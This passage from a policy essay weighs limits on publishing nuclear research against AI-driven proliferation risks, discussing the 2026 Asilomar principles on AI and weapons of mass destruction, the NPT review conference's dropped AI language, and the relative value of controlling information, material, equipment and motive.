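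Developing countries would have good reason to object to a broad limit. Many have long complained that export controls keep peaceful technology from them, and a graded system would probably give a few rich countries the power to decide whose researchers count as trustworthy. Shariati's warning that controls on knowledge would divide humanity into two classes applies to such a system. Shaw and colleagues similarly argue that a process for making AI rules would lack legitimacy if powerful Western states and their richest companies dominated it. Any graded system for nuclear data would need reviewers from many countries, even though more people would then see the sensitive material.

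If journals stopped accepting certain topics, inspectors would also lose evidence, because they read the scientific literature for signs of undeclared work. In 2004, for example, papers by current and former staff of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority led the IAEA to ask about nuclear experiments that Egypt had not reported. Scientists in a country with a secret programme still want careers and recognition, and sometimes publish more than their governments intended. A sudden halt in publication can also be a clue, as Georgy Flerov found in 1942, but it is less useful if the same rule has stopped publication in every country.

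It would also be hard to write rules that are both clear and safe to publish. Bloomfield and colleagues want precise, objective definitions so that scientists know what the rules cover and officials treat similar cases alike. In nuclear science, a weapon builder could use a precise public list of restricted details to learn what to look for. A vague list would reveal less, but researchers would have to guess what it covered, and cautious ones would withhold harmless work. Officials could publish broad categories and give specific advice in private, but researchers would then find that advice hard to challenge.

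### The Asilomar principles and the treaty conference

In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at the Asilomar conference grounds in California to discuss AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons. *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), an announcement by the James Martin Center, lists AI companies, American national laboratories and several foreign ministries among the participants. The site is symbolic for scientists because biologists met there in 1975 to agree on guidelines for genetic engineering, after voluntarily pausing some of their experiments.

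Two months later the organisers published seven principles, which they had adopted as the conference's secretariat after listening to the discussions. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) covers subjects from human control over nuclear weapons to disinformation. It proposes no limits on scientific publishing, but two of the principles bear on whether nuclear research should be published differently.

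Under the fourth principle, AI developers should assess new capabilities before releasing a model, consider whether these lower practical barriers to building weapons, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. Testing a model can show what it does with all the papers it has read, whereas a reviewer sees only one paper at a time. This is the only approach here that deals directly with the compilation problem, and it doesn't require scientists to withhold anything.

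However, the principle includes no thresholds, deadlines or penalties, and companies would have trouble applying it to nuclear weapons without help from people who know the secrets. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent forum where developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new AI abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. It also notes that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable models. The forum could give companies better advice, but it could not force them to follow it.

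The sixth principle pairs limits on access to dangerous capabilities with efforts to reduce the reasons states and other actors want them. This is sensible, since a government that feels threatened will look for a way around any limit. But reducing those reasons is far harder than limiting access. Journals and AI companies can't give a threatened government a security guarantee, and the secretariat does not explain who should do this work.

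Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and several states have agreed that the Asilomar process needs to continue, which is weaker than agreeing to follow the principles. The organisers plan a second conference for April 2027, with partners including the UN's disarmament research institute.

Governments have made less progress through the treaty itself. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the review conference in April 2026 that the treaty had to evolve to survive the age of AI, according to the United Nations' *Warheads proliferate, decades-old nuclear weapons treaty must evolve, warns UN chief* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reported that by mid-May the draft outcome mentioned "the risks related to nuclear weapons and emerging technologies, in particular artificial intelligence". Negotiators then removed all language on AI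 from the final draft.

Several states had asked for the wording because they were worried about AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, so this was not a decision about scientific papers. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), which compares the last two drafts, found that only Russia had opposed the wording. It would have had no formal effect anyway, because the conference ended without adopting any outcome document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the deadlock mainly to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme.

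The episode shows that the treaty is a poor place to negotiate detailed rules on AI and nuclear information. Its members could not keep even a general phrase about AI, and the next review conference is not until 2031. An agreement among the states with advanced nuclear laboratories would be quicker, but many other countries would see it as another exclusive club.

### Information, material and motive

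A weapon builder needs information, fissile material, equipment and a reason to build. A government could in principle stop a programme by blocking any of these, but fissile material is much easier to control than information. Inspectors can measure it, guards can protect it, and theft reduces the stock, whereas anyone can copy a paper without the owner noticing. Controls on material also work against a builder who has read everything, and they would still work if a future AI model deduced unpublished facts.

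Controls on equipment are less reliable, because a capable state can learn to make its own, as North Korea did with centrifuge parts. These controls still force a programme to spend time and money, and suspicious orders have exposed several buyers. Controls on publication usually give no such warning, because a government that blocks a paper doesn't learn who would have misused it.

Motive may be the most important of the four, since countries such as Sweden and Japan could have gone much further towards a bomb but apparently lacked a strong enough reason. It is also the hardest to influence. Broad limits on nuclear research could strengthen the motive by convincing some governments that they can't rely on others for peaceful technology. A government might then build its own enrichment plant, which would bring it closer to a bomb than access to journals would. Nobody has measured this effect,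 and it is probably small compared with the effect of fearing a neighbour or an invasion.

The best argument for controlling information is that controls on material sometimes fail. War has kept inspectors from seeing Iran's stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium, and a terrorist group could steal material from a badly guarded site. Someone who has material may lack only the knowledge to turn it into a weapon. But secrecy laws already cover much of that knowledge, and a state with its own enrichment industry has engineers who can work out some of the rest. Shaw and colleagues say that AI could eventually help technically advanced states overcome the obstacles to weaponization, but restrictions on journals would hinder those states least.

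New limits on publication make sense only for new engineering data or software that would solve a real problem for a weapon builder, that few people have copied, and that few civilian users need. Laboratories could review such work before release and share it through a secure system, with a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. The money needed to restrict the rest of the literature would be better spent on inspectors and on guarding or removing weapons-usable material at civilian sites.
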